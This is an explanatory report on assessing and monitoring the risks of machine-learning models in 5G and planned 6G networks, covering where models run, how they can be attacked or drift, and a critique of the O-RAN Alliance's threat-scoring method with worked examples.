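# Risk assessment and continuous monitoring of AI in 5G and future 6G networks

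## Where AI is used in 5G networks and how it can fail

A mobile network connects phones and other devices by radio to the internet and to each other. The current generation, 5G, entered commercial service in 2019, and engineers are now designing its successor, 6G. Operators, the companies that run these networks, long tuned them with fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Operators now leave part of that work to machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past data how to turn an input, such as the load on a cell over the last hour, into an output, such as a forecast of the load over the next hour.

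A wrong output from an AI model in a 5G network can slow a call, drop it or leave a street without coverage. The cause may be an attacker feeding the model false data, or a shift in traffic patterns since the model was trained. Risk assessment means working out where the models are used, how each could fail and how much harm would follow. Continuous monitoring means watching the models in service for signs of trouble, and both tasks first require a map of the network.

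*AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, an overview by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, divides a mobile network into five parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and controllers that connect phones by radio. The core network authenticates subscribers, manages sessions and routes traffic. A transport network links the sites, management software runs the whole network, and an interconnect network connects it to other operators. Ericsson says the AI components that need protection are in the RAN, the core's analytics function, the operator's support and business systems, and its security tools.

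### Models in the base station

When a passenger on a bus starts a video call, the phone's signal first reaches a base station. In O-RAN, a design with open interfaces between parts from different vendors, the base station consists of a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit (*Understanding O-RAN*, 2022). The radio unit sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit schedules it, choosing many times a second which phone may use which part of the channel. The central unit manages the connection as a whole, including the handover from one cell to the next as the bus moves.

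AI models have to make some of these choices very quickly. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) puts control loops such as radio scheduling below 10 milliseconds, so they stay inside the base station. The clearest example is link adaptation, the choice of how much data to load onto each transmission. If the base station loads too much, the phone cannot decode the transmission, so the base station has to send it again and the passenger's video freezes. Loading too little keeps the call going but wastes capacity that other users could have had.

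The older method applies rules to the phone's reports of signal quality. Ericsson (2026) describes replacing it with a neural network that runs on the base station's own hardware and predicts changes in radio conditions. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) gives the prediction time in microseconds and lists related features that steer the antenna's beams and estimate a user's location. Nobody can review individual decisions at that speed before they take effect, but an operator can test the model beforehand and monitor its results in bulk afterwards.

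### The two O-RAN controllers

Slower decisions go to one of O-RAN's two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), platforms that host control applications. The near-real-time RIC acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC takes more than 1 second and hosts applications called rApps. Outside companies may write either kind.

5GWorldPro (2026), a training firm, sets out one turn of an xApp's loop:

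1. The xApp subscribes to reports from the base station: the share of the channel in use, the signal strength at each phone, handovers.
2. The base station sends them, at intervals or when something happens.
3. The xApp's logic, which may be a trained model, works out an action.
4. The xApp sends a control message back, and the base station adjusts its settings.

These reports are an example of telemetry, the measurements that a network reports about itself. For the bus passenger, an xApp might detect that the current cell is nearly full and move the phone to an emptier neighbouring cell. If the xApp's information about the cells is wrong, it moves the phone to a weak or crowded one, and the call stutters or drops. The xApp sets the conditions under which the fast scheduler works, but does not replace it.

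Two features of the design determine how far a mistake can spread. According to ETSI, each base-station node connects to only one near-real-time controller, while one controller may serve many nodes, so a single faulty xApp can disrupt the network across a whole district. The controller also keeps a shared data store in which applications read and write information about cells and phones. This saves each xApp from collecting its own data but makes the applications depend on one another. A false value in the store, whether planted deliberately or caused by a bug, reaches every application that reads it.

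The non-real-time controller is part of the operator's management software and works with longer histories. A power-saving rApp might use weeks of load data to select which cells to switch off at night. A bad choice leaves a hole in coverage or crowds users onto the neighbouring cells. How an operator undoes the rApp's action depends on how the rApp carried it out. It can send temporary policies to the near-real-time controller over the A1 interface, which override the stored configuration and disappear when that controller restarts. It can also change the configuration itself through the management interface, and that change stays until someone reverses it.

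The two loops can also disturb each other. ETSI notes that control of any one task is stable only if the slower loop takes significantly longer than the faster loop below it. Otherwise, the slower loop corrects a situation that the faster one has already changed.

The same document requires the base station to keep providing service if the near-real-time controller fails, though perhaps with some loss of optimisation. This safeguard does not cover a controller that is running normally but sending bad instructions, which is the source of most of the dangers in this field.

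### The core network and management software

The passenger's call now passes into the core. One function there registers the phone and follows its movements, another sets up the data session, and a third, the policy control function, sets the session's speed and priority. Alongside them sits the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data and supplies analytics and predictions to the rest. It draws on all three of these functions, on subscriber records, on outside applications and on the management system, as 3GPP's *Reference Architecture for Data Analytics* sets out. (3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, is the body that standardises mobile networks.)

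The NWDAF has two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them. An operator may install them together or in separate places. Other functions subscribe to a prediction or request one when they need it, so the NWDAF does not run on a fixed timescale as the RAN controllers do.

*AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes what this changed for a session like the video call. Up to Release 18 of the standards, the policy function chose quality settings, checked whether the service was good enough, and tried again if it was not, sometimes several times. In Release 19, it can send the NWDAF the quality it wants and receive several possible settings, each with the predicted user experience. This saves time when the predictions are sound, but poor predictions lead the policy function to pick a poor setting, possibly for a whole group of users at once.

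A second use is detecting and predicting signalling storms, which are sudden floods of control messages that can overwhelm the core. The NWDAF monitors successful and failed messaging attempts and the load on each function, then reports the likely source of a storm or issues a warning of a future one, with a period of validity. The operator's policy determines the response. If the NWDAF misses a storm, phones over a wide area may be unable to register, while a false warning may lead the operator to restrict devices that were behaving normally.

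In a draft study of its own AI work, 3GPP (2025) collects the definitions needed to tell whether these predictions have become unreliable. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by all predictions, given together with the number of samples. This measure can count a good forecast as an error. If the NWDAF forecasts an overload and another function prevents it, the forecast is recorded as wrong unless someone knows about the action. The standards therefore include a separate message, "analytics feedback information", which a function uses to report that it has acted on an earlier prediction.

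Management software has the most time to act, often minutes or longer, and the widest reach. It reads performance figures and fault reports from the whole network. Its analytics function can train a model to find and repair coverage gaps, then send it to base stations to run. It can also supply models to the NWDAF, as Taksande and colleagues describe. Models therefore often run somewhere other than where they were trained, and a mistake in one training system can affect hundreds of cells.

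AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and call network tools, are newer still. They have a larger role in planned 6G designs.

### Attacks, drift and faults

Ericsson distinguishes three relations between AI and network security. Attackers can use AI, for example to pick out the most valuable targets. Defenders can use it to detect intrusions. The AI components in the network can also come under attack themselves. Risk assessment of network AI concerns the third relation, which overlaps slightly with the second. For example, the NWDAF's storm detector is a defensive tool, but it is also a model that an attacker could try to fool.

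Adversarial interference is the deliberate manipulation of a model's data, code, inputs or outputs to change what the network does. It differs from ordinary radio interference, where one signal unintentionally disturbs another. However, an attacker could carry out adversarial interference by transmitting a radio signal to mislead a model.

Evasion means altering the input to a model in use, without changing the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, if someone falsifies the load reports that reach a traffic-steering xApp, the xApp may send phones to a cell that is already full.

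In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data, feedback or the model's parameters so that the model learns or keeps wrong behaviour. A power-saving rApp trained on falsified traffic records might learn to switch off a busy cell every Friday evening, and it would continue after the false records stopped. Release 19 creates a possible channel for poisoning by letting the NWDAF train a model jointly with outside applications, each of which keeps its raw data private and shares only intermediate results. This protects subscribers but prevents the operator from inspecting the data behind a partner's contribution.

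Model theft means copying a model, or enough of its behaviour to build a substitute. Ericsson classes it as a privacy attack, following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An xApp with access to the inputs and outputs of a rival's traffic-steering model could collect enough data to copy it. The theft does not immediately affect the network, so it will not show up in service figures. The owner loses intellectual property, and an attacker with a copy can use it to test evasion attacks privately.

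Drift is a change in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes a trained model less accurate. It can happen without an attack. Taksande and colleagues point out that the data behind network models varies over time and between regions, so operators often need separate models to stay accurate in each region. For example, if a load forecasting model was trained on a district's traffic before a stadium opened there, its forecasts will be wrong on match days.

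The remaining failures are ordinary software and configuration faults. An update might change the unit of a measurement without changing the model that uses it. Two applications that each work correctly alone might also conflict, for example if one moves phones onto a cell while the other reduces that cell's power. Such conflicts are expected to be common enough that the O-RAN Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024* includes a first technical report on them. The report covers conflicts between xApps over control of base stations, but not conflicts between rApps.

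These categories describe the causes of failures, but an operator sees only the effects. A crowded cell looks much the same whether the load reports were false, out of date or in the wrong unit. The categories can also overlap. Ericsson observes that an intruder who exploits an ordinary weakness in a server may disable the AI system running on it without knowing the system was there.

### Who sets the rules

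No single body governs AI in mobile networks. Four matter most.

| Body | General role | Part that concerns AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Standards for the 5G system: radio interface, base stations, core, management and security | The NWDAF; models for the radio interface and base stations; management of model training, testing and deployment |
| O-RAN Alliance | The controllers and open interfaces that O-RAN adds to 3GPP's radio network | xApps, rApps and the delivery of models between controllers; a threat analysis |
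| ETSI | European standards; republication of 3GPP and O-RAN specifications | Its own standards for securing AI |
| GSMA | Trade association of mobile operators; industry guidance and a security assurance scheme for equipment makers | Guidance to operators on responsible use of AI |

ETSI publishes some documents that other organizations wrote, which can mislead newcomers. The O-RAN Alliance wrote the architecture description that ETSI issued in March 2026, and 3GPP wrote the NWDAF specification that ETSI published as *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024).

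3GPP divides its own work among several groups. One designs the core's architecture, another its security, a third the management of models, and several more handle the radio side. By late 2025 so many of them had AI projects that 3GPP was checking whether they meant the same things by "training", "testing" and "lifecycle". The resulting draft study includes the principle that the system should be able to return to operation without AI whenever that is necessary to protect performance. This is called a fallback, a simpler method or fixed setting that takes over when a model is not trusted. 3GPP's member organisations have not approved the draft, and it is not binding.

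None of these standards specifies the model itself. 3GPP leaves models and their algorithms to whoever implements them. For an xApp that steers traffic, 3GPP defines many of the measurements it reads, the O-RAN Alliance defines the interface that carries them, and the vendor alone determines how the model turns them into a command. At a meeting recorded in the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *AI RAN for 6G* (2026), the testing laboratory UK SONIC Labs argued that the standards bodies still need to develop frameworks for validating and testing AI throughout its working life.

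### What operators run today

The same meeting summary describes AI in 5G as "largely a feature", which vendors add to a network that would work without it. The public record from 2025 and 2026 fits that description. Most of that record concerns the base station, especially link adaptation.

Ericsson began selling its first package of these features in the second quarter of 2026. It says they increase download throughput by up to 20 percent and spectral efficiency, the amount of data that a given band of spectrum carries, by up to 10 percent. The company reports "more than 15 deployments and trials worldwide", a count that does not separate deployments from trials.

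According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*, T-Mobile in the United States began trials of AI link adaptation in the second quarter of 2025, extended them to Los Angeles, New York and other markets, and aimed for commercial use in the third quarter of 2026. Ericsson reported in May 2026 that the neural network raised spectral efficiency on live traffic by close to 10 percent and download throughput by up to 15 percent over the rule-based method, about the same as in earlier, smaller tests. These figures come from a vendor and its customer, and there is no special reason to doubt them. However, they measure speed in normal operation, not how the model behaves when someone manipulates its input.

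AT&T (2026) demonstrated the same function in March on base-station software running on an Intel server chip. By October, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) reported gains from AI features at both AT&T and Verizon. SoftBank (2026) completed a field trial in Japan with commercially available hardware and software. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Optus in Australia has seen improvements on its live network in link adaptation and in predicting and compensating for coverage gaps. In the same article, SK Telecom of South Korea cautions that it is still hard to spread such functions across equipment from several vendors. Nokia's competing platform is further off. Orange was still preparing to test it on a live network in September, according to *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026). Nokia is aiming for the product in 2027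 and its largest gains in 2028, according to *Nokia preps AI-RAN in 2027, 100% spectral gains in 2028* (Blackman, 2026).

There is less evidence of how AI is used in the core network. Release 19 defines what an NWDAF may do, but an operator can comply without switching on every function. An assessor should therefore ask which analytics are live and which other functions act on them.

Some operators have also begun to use automation that acts on its own findings. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)*, cites Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile, whose closed-loop systems work within limits that people have set. Operators are more cautious with AI agents. According to Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, they are deploying agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, but letting agents carry out operational decisions without a person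 remains a longer-term ambition.

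## Listing AI components and scoring their risks

Before an operator can test or monitor its AI models, it needs a list of them. It then works out who could interfere with each model and how, and scores each possible attack by how much harm it would do and how likely it is. The scores help the operator decide which models to test first and where to add protection.

The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) is a guide to this work. Version 5.0 describes 37 attacks on AI and gives each one a risk score. It also describes attacks on the controllers, the interfaces and the cloud platform. Its advice is not binding. The guide is for O-RAN systems, so an operator has to extend its approach to the NWDAF and other models in the core network.

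### The inventory

The table below gives invented examples of how four kinds of model might appear in an operator's inventory. Each row contains what an assessor needs to know.

| Model | Owner | Data sources | Decision | What it can change | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link adaptation in the base station | Radio performance team | Phones' reports of signal quality | How much data to load onto each transmission | Transmission settings in one base station | The older rule-based method |
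| Traffic-steering xApp | Radio operations team | Base-station reports, shared data store | Which phones to move to another cell | Handovers across a district | The base stations' own handover rules |
| Power-saving rApp | Energy team | Weeks of load records | Which cells to switch off at night | Configuration of every cell in a region | Leave all cells on |
| NWDAF load forecast | Core network team | Core functions, subscriber records, outside applications | Expected load on each function | Nothing directly, but the policy control function acts on the forecast | Fixed quality settings |

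Models inside a vendor's product are easy to miss. A link adaptation model may arrive in a routine software update, and the operator's staff may know it only as a feature with a brand name. The assessor therefore has to ask each vendor which features use a trained model, whether the operator can switch the model off, and what the network would use instead.

The owner is the person who can order the model switched off and who answers for the result. It is harder to decide who this is when one company wrote the application, another supplied the controller and a third runs the network. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability*, a paper from Virginia Tech, warns that risks can be missed when vendors use different testing frameworks. It proposes a chart showing who is responsible for each risk, who is accountable, who supports the work, and whom to consult or inform.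 For the power-saving rApp, the energy team might be responsible for running the model, while the head of radio operations is accountable for any loss of coverage. If nobody will accept that accountability, the operator has already found a problem, even before scoring the risks.

The assessor should trace each measurement back to its source. A load record may start in a base station, pass through the management system and sit in a database for weeks before the rApp reads it, and someone could alter it at any of those points. Training data and live data need separate entries, because poisoning affects the first and evasion the second. The O-RAN ALLIANCE also lists the trained model, its predictions, the controllers' software and the firmware of the chips that run the models as possible targets. The inventory should also include the software libraries that a model depends on. In February 2026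 the alliance added checks on these dependencies to its security requirements, according to its *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026).

The column on what the model can change should list every permission it has, including those it never uses. A power-saving rApp needs to switch certain cells on and off. If its account can also change antenna settings and handover rules, an attacker who takes over the rApp can change them too. The threat report includes the case of a malicious or compromised rApp misusing management services that the controller makes available to it. Removing unused permissions is often the easiest way to reduce the harm an attack could do.

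The fallback needs to be assessed as carefully as the model. If the fallback for the power-saving rApp is a simple rule that switches off any cell with a reported load below 5 percent, false load reports would cause errors in both the rule and the model. A fallback that leaves all cells on would use more electricity but would not depend on the reports. The operator also has to be able to return to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. The O-RAN ALLIANCE extended its requirements on failed updates and rollback in July 2026, according to its *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026).

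### Who could interfere

An application on a controller can harm the network from inside. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an untrusted supplier may deliver a malicious rApp, or someone may hide a backdoor, a secret means of control, in an rApp from a trusted supplier. Either could disrupt model training and the policies that the non-real-time controller sends to the near-real-time one. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) gives third-party rApps their own threat analysis. An attacker can also break into a legitimate application through an ordinary software flaw.

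A data supplier may be another company, such as a partner that trains a model jointly with the operator, or another department's database. According to the threat report, someone who controls a data source can poison a model knowing only its inputs and outputs, not its algorithm or settings. The supplier has valid credentials and the operator expects its data, so the delivery does not look like a break-in.

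An insider, such as an engineer with an administrator's account, can change a model's parameters, its code or the feedback it learns from. An outsider who steals the engineer's password can do the same. For scoring, the only difference is that the outsider must first obtain the privileges.

The last type of attacker has only a radio and no account on any of the operator's systems. They can jam a signal, imitate one, or connect many ordinary devices to create demand that is real but misleading. If a jammer degrades signal quality in one cell, a traffic-steering xApp may move that cell's phones elsewhere. Version 5.0 does not cover this case directly. It gives jamming and fake signals the maximum score, but as attacks on the radio link, and its entry for evasion covers tampering with a model's input inside the two controllers. An operator should add an entry for radio signals meant to mislead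 a model.

These differences also affect which protections help. The alliance maps each threat to a set of general security principles. It assigns mutual authentication, in which two systems verify each other's identity, and access control to all 37 AI threats, but assigns robustness to none. Authentication and access control make it harder for an outsider to reach the data or the model, but they do much less against a supplier with valid credentials and nothing against an attacker transmitting from nearby.

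### Matching attackers to threats

The alliance sorts the 37 AI threats into 12 families. The table shows how many threats in each family received a High or Medium risk rating in version 5.0; none received a Low rating.

| Family | What the attacker does | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Alters or mislabels data, or extracts information through queries | 0 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Plants false training data | 3 | 0 |
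| Membership inference | Works out whether a person's data was used in training | 3 | 0 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model | 0 | 3 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model | 1 | 1 |
| Supply chain | Corrupts data, code, libraries or chips before the operator receives them | 1 | 5 |
| Output integrity | Alters the model's output | 2 | 0 |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters or code | 3 | 1 |
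| Model skewing | Manipulates training data or feedback | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer learning | Attacks a model through an earlier model it was built from | 1 | 3 |
| Energy and latency | Learns from the model's power use and timing, or overloads it | 0 | 3 |
| Evasion | Alters the live input | 1 | 0 |

For each model in the inventory, an assessor asks which attackers could carry out which families of attack. This rules out many combinations. If a model learned only from anonymous load counts, membership inference would reveal little about any subscriber. If the operator trained a model from scratch, an attacker cannot compromise it through an earlier model. The power-saving rApp remains open to poisoning of its load history, evasion through false reports during operation, changes to its code, and tampering with its commands on the way to the cells.

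The list covers deliberate attacks and has no family for drift or ordinary software faults, although either can switch off the same cell. An operator that wants one ranking of all its AI risks has to add both to the list and score them on the same scales.

### How the O-RAN method works

The O-RAN ALLIANCE assigns each threat a severity from 1 to 3 and a likelihood from 1 to 3, then multiplies them. Severity depends mainly on the kind of harm:

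| Harm to | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal data unlikely to identify a subscriber | Personal data that can identify a subscriber | Sensitive data, such as health or biometric records |
| Confidentiality | Internal information of no special value | Passwords, configuration data | Trade secrets, master keys |
| Integrity | Minor or unnoticeable effect on the system | Change to some functions or outputs | Complete change in normal functioning |
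| Availability | Interruption of seconds to hours | Hours to days | Days to weeks |

Scores for attacks on radio units, distributed units and the link between them also depend on the number of units affected. This factor is rated Low for one distributed unit with a single radio unit, Medium for one distributed unit with several radio units, and High for several distributed units. Attacks on the network's clocks have their own scale.

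Likelihood has five factors:

| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Administrator's or other elevated privileges | Direct access to the target system | The internet or another untrusted network |
| Exposed interfaces | Few | Some | Many |
| Existing O-RAN controls | Work against insiders and outsiders | Work against outsiders only | None yet |
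| Type of attack | Outer defences suffice, no threat from inside | Damaging attack | Reconnaissance |
| Open-source and bought-in software | Widely used and well supported | Moderate support, late patches | Little support, no regular patches |

The fourth factor comes from "zero trust", a security approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network. The alliance considers reconnaissance (quiet information gathering) more likely than damage because defenders notice damage quickly. This reasoning applies to an attack that crashes a server, but less well to one that misleads an AI model, because the effects can look like an ordinary fault. According to the threat report, slow poisoning by a well-informed attacker is very hard to detect.

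The alliance's name for the third factor, "adverse impacts", is confusing because the factor measures whether protections exist. It can also count towards severity, mostly for threats to the cloud platform. An assessor who uses it in both scores will count the same control twice.

The product of the two levels falls into one of three bands:

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
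| **Severity 3** | 3, Medium | 6, High | 9, High |
| **Severity 2** | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, High |
| **Severity 1** | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium |

The numbers are ranks, so a score of 6 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 3. The bands also hide some improvements. If a control lowers the likelihood of a severe attack from 3 to 2, the score falls from 9 to 6 but the risk stays High, so an operator that reports only the band will see no benefit from the control it paid for. It is better to record the likelihood and severity levels and the reason for each.

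### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants the power-saving rApp to switch off a busy cell in the evening. The attacker uses evasion, falsifying the load reports so that the cell appears almost empty.

The rApp controls cells across a region, and false reports could make it switch off several at once, so the assessor gives this a severity of 3. To falsify the reports, an attacker needs direct access to the system that stores them, but any account with write access is enough, so the likelihood is 2. The risk score is 3 × 2 = 6, which is High and matches the published rating for evasion.

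The operator then allows only the base stations' own software and two administrators to change load records, and it checks a digital signature on each record before the rApp uses it. An attacker would now need elevated privileges, so the likelihood falls to 1 and the score to 3 (Medium). The lower score applies only to attackers who have to break into the database. The operator needs separate rows for a compromised base station, which could still sign false reports, and for a crowd of devices that suddenly disconnect, which could still make a cell look empty.

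The operator could also reduce the severity by forbidding the rApp to switch off the last cell that covers any street, and by having cells switch on again automatically when their neighbours fill up. The same attack would then slow some connections without removing coverage. With a severity of 2 and the original likelihood of 2, the score is 4. If access is also restricted, the score is 2 × 1 = 2, which is Low. Limits on what the model may do also reduce the harm from any other attacker, and from drift and software faults.

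Both controls rest on assumptions that someone has to check. A scoring table doesn't show how far the load reports must change before this rApp makes a bad choice, so this needs testing before deployment. The score is also valid only while the controls stay in place. If an administrator later grants write access to a third-party application, the likelihood returns to 2. The alliance's own table has a similar condition outside the AI section, where it rates the likelihood of eavesdropping on the radio units' management traffic as Low only if the operator turns on encryption.

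### Problems with the published AI scores

An operator could save effort by copying the scores from the threat report. For AI, those scores have several weaknesses.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE table gives all 37 AI threats High severity, so only likelihood separates the 17 High risks from the 20 Medium ones. None can be rated Low, because High severity counts as 3 and the lowest possible score, severity times likelihood, is then 3, which is above the Low range. Other parts of the table use the whole scale. Tampering with security logs, for example, has Medium severity.

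The reason appears in the written justifications. For integrity, High severity means a complete change in how the system normally works. The usual justification for an AI threat is a "major change in normal AI/ML functioning", which describes harm to the model, but the operator needs to know about harm to the network. A completely misled link adaptation model in one base station would get the same score of 3 as a completely misled power-saving rApp, although the first slows down the phones nearby and the second can remove coverage from part of a city.

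The impact descriptions are similarly general. One row mentions self-driving cars and healthcare, and the evasion row mentions fooling an authentication system. Only three of the 37 rows list loss of availability as an effect, and the evasion row is not one of them, even though loss of service is the main danger when a model can switch off cells. An assessor who reads only the published row would treat the attack in the worked example as a problem of wrong data.

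Similar attacks also have different ratings. In threat T-AIML-IM-2, an attacker alters the samples given to a deployed model to create adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it err. In threat T-AIML-EV-01, an attacker tampers with a model's input while the model is in use. These are the same attack for the power-saving rApp, but the first has a Low likelihood and a Medium risk, while the second has a Medium likelihood and a High risk.

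Poisoning threats are also rated differently depending on where they are listed. Inserting or modifying training samples is a Medium risk under input manipulation but a High risk under data poisoning and model skewing. Mislabelling training data is Medium as a separate threat but High as part of model skewing. Reconstructing training data is rated less likely when the attack requires inside knowledge of the model, but all three kinds of data poisoning are rated equally likely, even though the knowledge they require ranges from almost none to complete.

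The largest difference concerns third-party software. The row for AI libraries with flaws or backdoors scores 3 × 1 = 3, while the use of components with known flaws scores 3 × 3 = 9 in the section on open-source code. Planted backdoors are rarer than accidental flaws, but the AI row covers both. An rApp built on an outdated machine-learning library matches both rows, so it would get both 3 and 9, the lowest and highest scores a severe threat can have.

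This is partly because the method has no rule for combining the likelihood factors. Two threats outside the AI section show this: an attack from the internet through weak access control, and an attack through poor authentication of O-RAN components. Both are rated High for the access an attacker needs and Medium for existing controls. But the first has a Medium overall likelihood, with the explanation that the attack takes several steps, while the second has a High one. A reader cannot reproduce these results from the factors, though experts may reasonably disagree about such cases. Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2026) criticise O-RAN security assessment more broadly, describing current practice as often manual, labour-intensive and subjective, with inconsistent results.

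The likelihoods for AI also depart from the method's definitions. All 20 Low ratings rest on the claim that the attack needs "high sophistication", but in the likelihood table, a Low level for this factor means that the attacker needs elevated privileges, and the table does not mention skill. The zero-trust text also sets a minimum likelihood of Medium because intruders may already be inside. The alliance applied this zero-trust factor to rApps, where it produced Medium likelihoods, but did not list it for any AI threat. If it had applied the minimum, every AI threat would score at least 3 × 2 = 6 and all 37 would be High, so the ratings would be consistent but would not help decide which threats to address first.

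The threat report is still useful to an operator because its list is a good check against forgetting a type of attack. Its scores are a weaker guide. The alliance states that severity varies strongly with the use and the deployment, and it advises operators to do their own analysis for each use case. An operator should therefore recalculate the scores for each model in its inventory. It can avoid most of the inconsistencies by merging rows that describe the same attack and writing down one rule for combining factors, such as taking the highest. Two people should also score each model separately and compare their reasons.

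The *Open RAN Security Report* by the Quad governments (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) rates the risks of open radio networks, proposes mitigations and names an owner for each type of mitigation, which the O-RAN scoring table does not do. An appendix lists duplicate threats in the O-RAN analysis, so overlapping entries are not limited to AI. The report lists AI poisoning as an open challenge, separately from the risks and mitigations summarised in its conclusions. For an operator, it is more useful as a model for assigning mitigation work than as a source of AI scores.

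### Skill, access and AI-assisted attackers

The Low ratings for skill deserve particular attention because attackers can now use AI to write code, look for software flaws and draft convincing messages to an operator's staff. If that help raised all 20 Low likelihoods by one step, each score would double from 3 to 6, and every AI threat would again be High.

There are good reasons not to raise all the scores. To mislead the power-saving rApp, an attacker has to reach the load records, find out which ones the model reads, and learn how low the reported load must be before the rApp switches a cell off. An AI tool may help the attacker break in and can help analyse the data afterwards, but it does not supply an administrator's account, and the details of one operator's model are not public. An AI-assisted intrusion into a telecom company's office systems or customer database therefore shows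 that attackers can get in, but it is not an attack on a network model and does not show that they could control one from there.

The operator should record the skill, access and knowledge of the model that an attack requires separately. If a likelihood is rated Low only because the attack requires skill, the operator should raise it to Medium. Low may still be right if the attack also requires well-protected privileges or physical access. For example, tampering with the chips that run a model requires access to the hardware or its manufacture. By contrast, an attacker can plant a flaw in a public software library without any access to the operator's network, and the operator then installs the library.

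The skill argument is also hard to apply to an attacker with only a radio. Misleading a signal-processing model with a transmitted signal may take great expertise, so its likelihood would be Low by the reasoning in version 5.0. But the likelihood table defines an attack from an untrusted network as High, and anyone can transmit. A sensible assessor would start from High and lower the rating only if tests with real equipment show that the attack is difficult.

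### Changes since version 5.0

Version 8.0 of the O-RAN Alliance's threat report, from February 2026, adds new evasion threats with risk assessments and lists the weaknesses behind each existing AI threat, according to its release note, which does not include the new scores. The additions fill an obvious gap, since version 5.0 had only one entry under the name "evasion". An assessor should check whether the new entries cover signals sent over the air, and whether the older entry for adversarial examples still has a lower rating.

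On the same date, the alliance updated a separate study of AI security in O-RAN. The update changed the impact and likelihood ratings of the threat from third-party libraries, which had scored 3, compared with 9 for open-source components. The release note doesn't show whether the ratings rose or fell. The update also added two threats: a model's reliance on other software or models, and the removal of a watermark, a hidden mark that lets owners prove a model is theirs.

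Version 9.0 followed in July 2026. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the method now explicitly includes residual risk, the risk that remains once the applicable security requirements are in force. In the worked example above, evasion scored 6 before the operator restricted access and 3 afterwards, so a table with only one of those scores is easy to misread. In version 5.0, the column for assumed controls is empty for every AI threat, so a reader cannot tell what protection is assumed in the scores. Version 9.0 also corrects the links between some AI threats and the assets they affect, and clarifies the use of the words "severity" and "impact".

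Some of the old justifications are also out of date. Version 5.0 gave several rApp threats a High rating for missing controls partly because there was no testing framework for rApps. By February 2026 the alliance had published tests of how rApps communicate with the controller, including tests for training, finding and deploying models. These check whether an rApp follows the standard, so a malicious rApp might pass them all. The new security requirements for verifying software authenticity and continuously monitoring AI are more relevant to the risk, but an operator can lower a score on that basis only after confirming that its suppliers have implemented them.

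An assessor should also check the edition. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) came out in June 2025 under the same title, but it reproduces version 3.0. Its section on machine-learning threats takes up about one page, compared with nine in version 5.0. An operator that cites the ETSI edition in a contract is therefore asking its supplier to consider a much shorter list of threats. There may also be changes after version 9.0, since O-RAN ALLIANCE announced another 66 new or updated documents on its *News & Events* page on October 11, 2026.

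### More detailed methods

With the O-RAN method, a small team can score a whole inventory quickly, without special software or a laboratory. For the few models that could do the most damage, an operator may want more than a choice between three levels.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed a method for assessing individual models. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation (2025)* reviews a large number of attacks relevant to O-RAN and demonstrates one on a traffic-steering model. It then combines the threats and possible countermeasures into a procedure and a software tool that assess the risk for one specific use of machine learning. This addresses the main weakness of the published O-RAN scores, which rate an attack in general, regardless of what the model controls. The method takes more work for each model because the assessor has to know how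 the model gets its data, what it decides and who can reach it. A good inventory contains most of this information, but a vendor may be unwilling to disclose some of it.

Another approach is to try the attacks. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* tests attacks that cut off or degrade service, which by one count made up 60 percent of the risks found as of 2024. The researchers ran them on an open-source reference network against several of the interfaces between O-RAN components, including the one between the two controllers and the one between the near-real-time controller and the base station. They also related the results to the O-RAN threat model.

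Such experiments let an operator base a likelihood score on observation instead of a guess. If an attack fails repeatedly against a realistic copy of the network, the operator has a reason to lower its score, though a more skilled team might still succeed. If the attack works within hours, it was wrong to rate its likelihood Low on the grounds that it requires high sophistication. The experiment needs a laboratory and people who can carry out the attack safely. A reference network may also lack protections that a commercial one has, or have protections that the operator never turned on. Tests of the interfaces show whether an attacker could alter or block a model's data, but not how the model would respond.

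Quantitative modelling uses probabilities and costs in place of levels. The assessor breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies them. In an invented example for the power-saving rApp, an attacker has a 5 percent chance each year of gaining access to the load records. An attacker with access has a 40 percent chance of getting false records past the operator's checks, and records that pass have a 50 percent chance of causing the rApp to switch off a busy cell. The yearly probability of an outage is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent. If the outage would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year.

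This lets the operator compare the costs and benefits of a control. Better checks that halve the second probability would save $1,000 a year on average, so they are worthwhile if they cost less than that. In the O-RAN matrix, the same improvement might not change the score. The method also shows which estimate matters most. If the chance of access is 1 percent, the checks save only $200 a year, but if it is 20 percent, they save $4,000. The operator should therefore find out how well it protects the load records before debating the other numbers.

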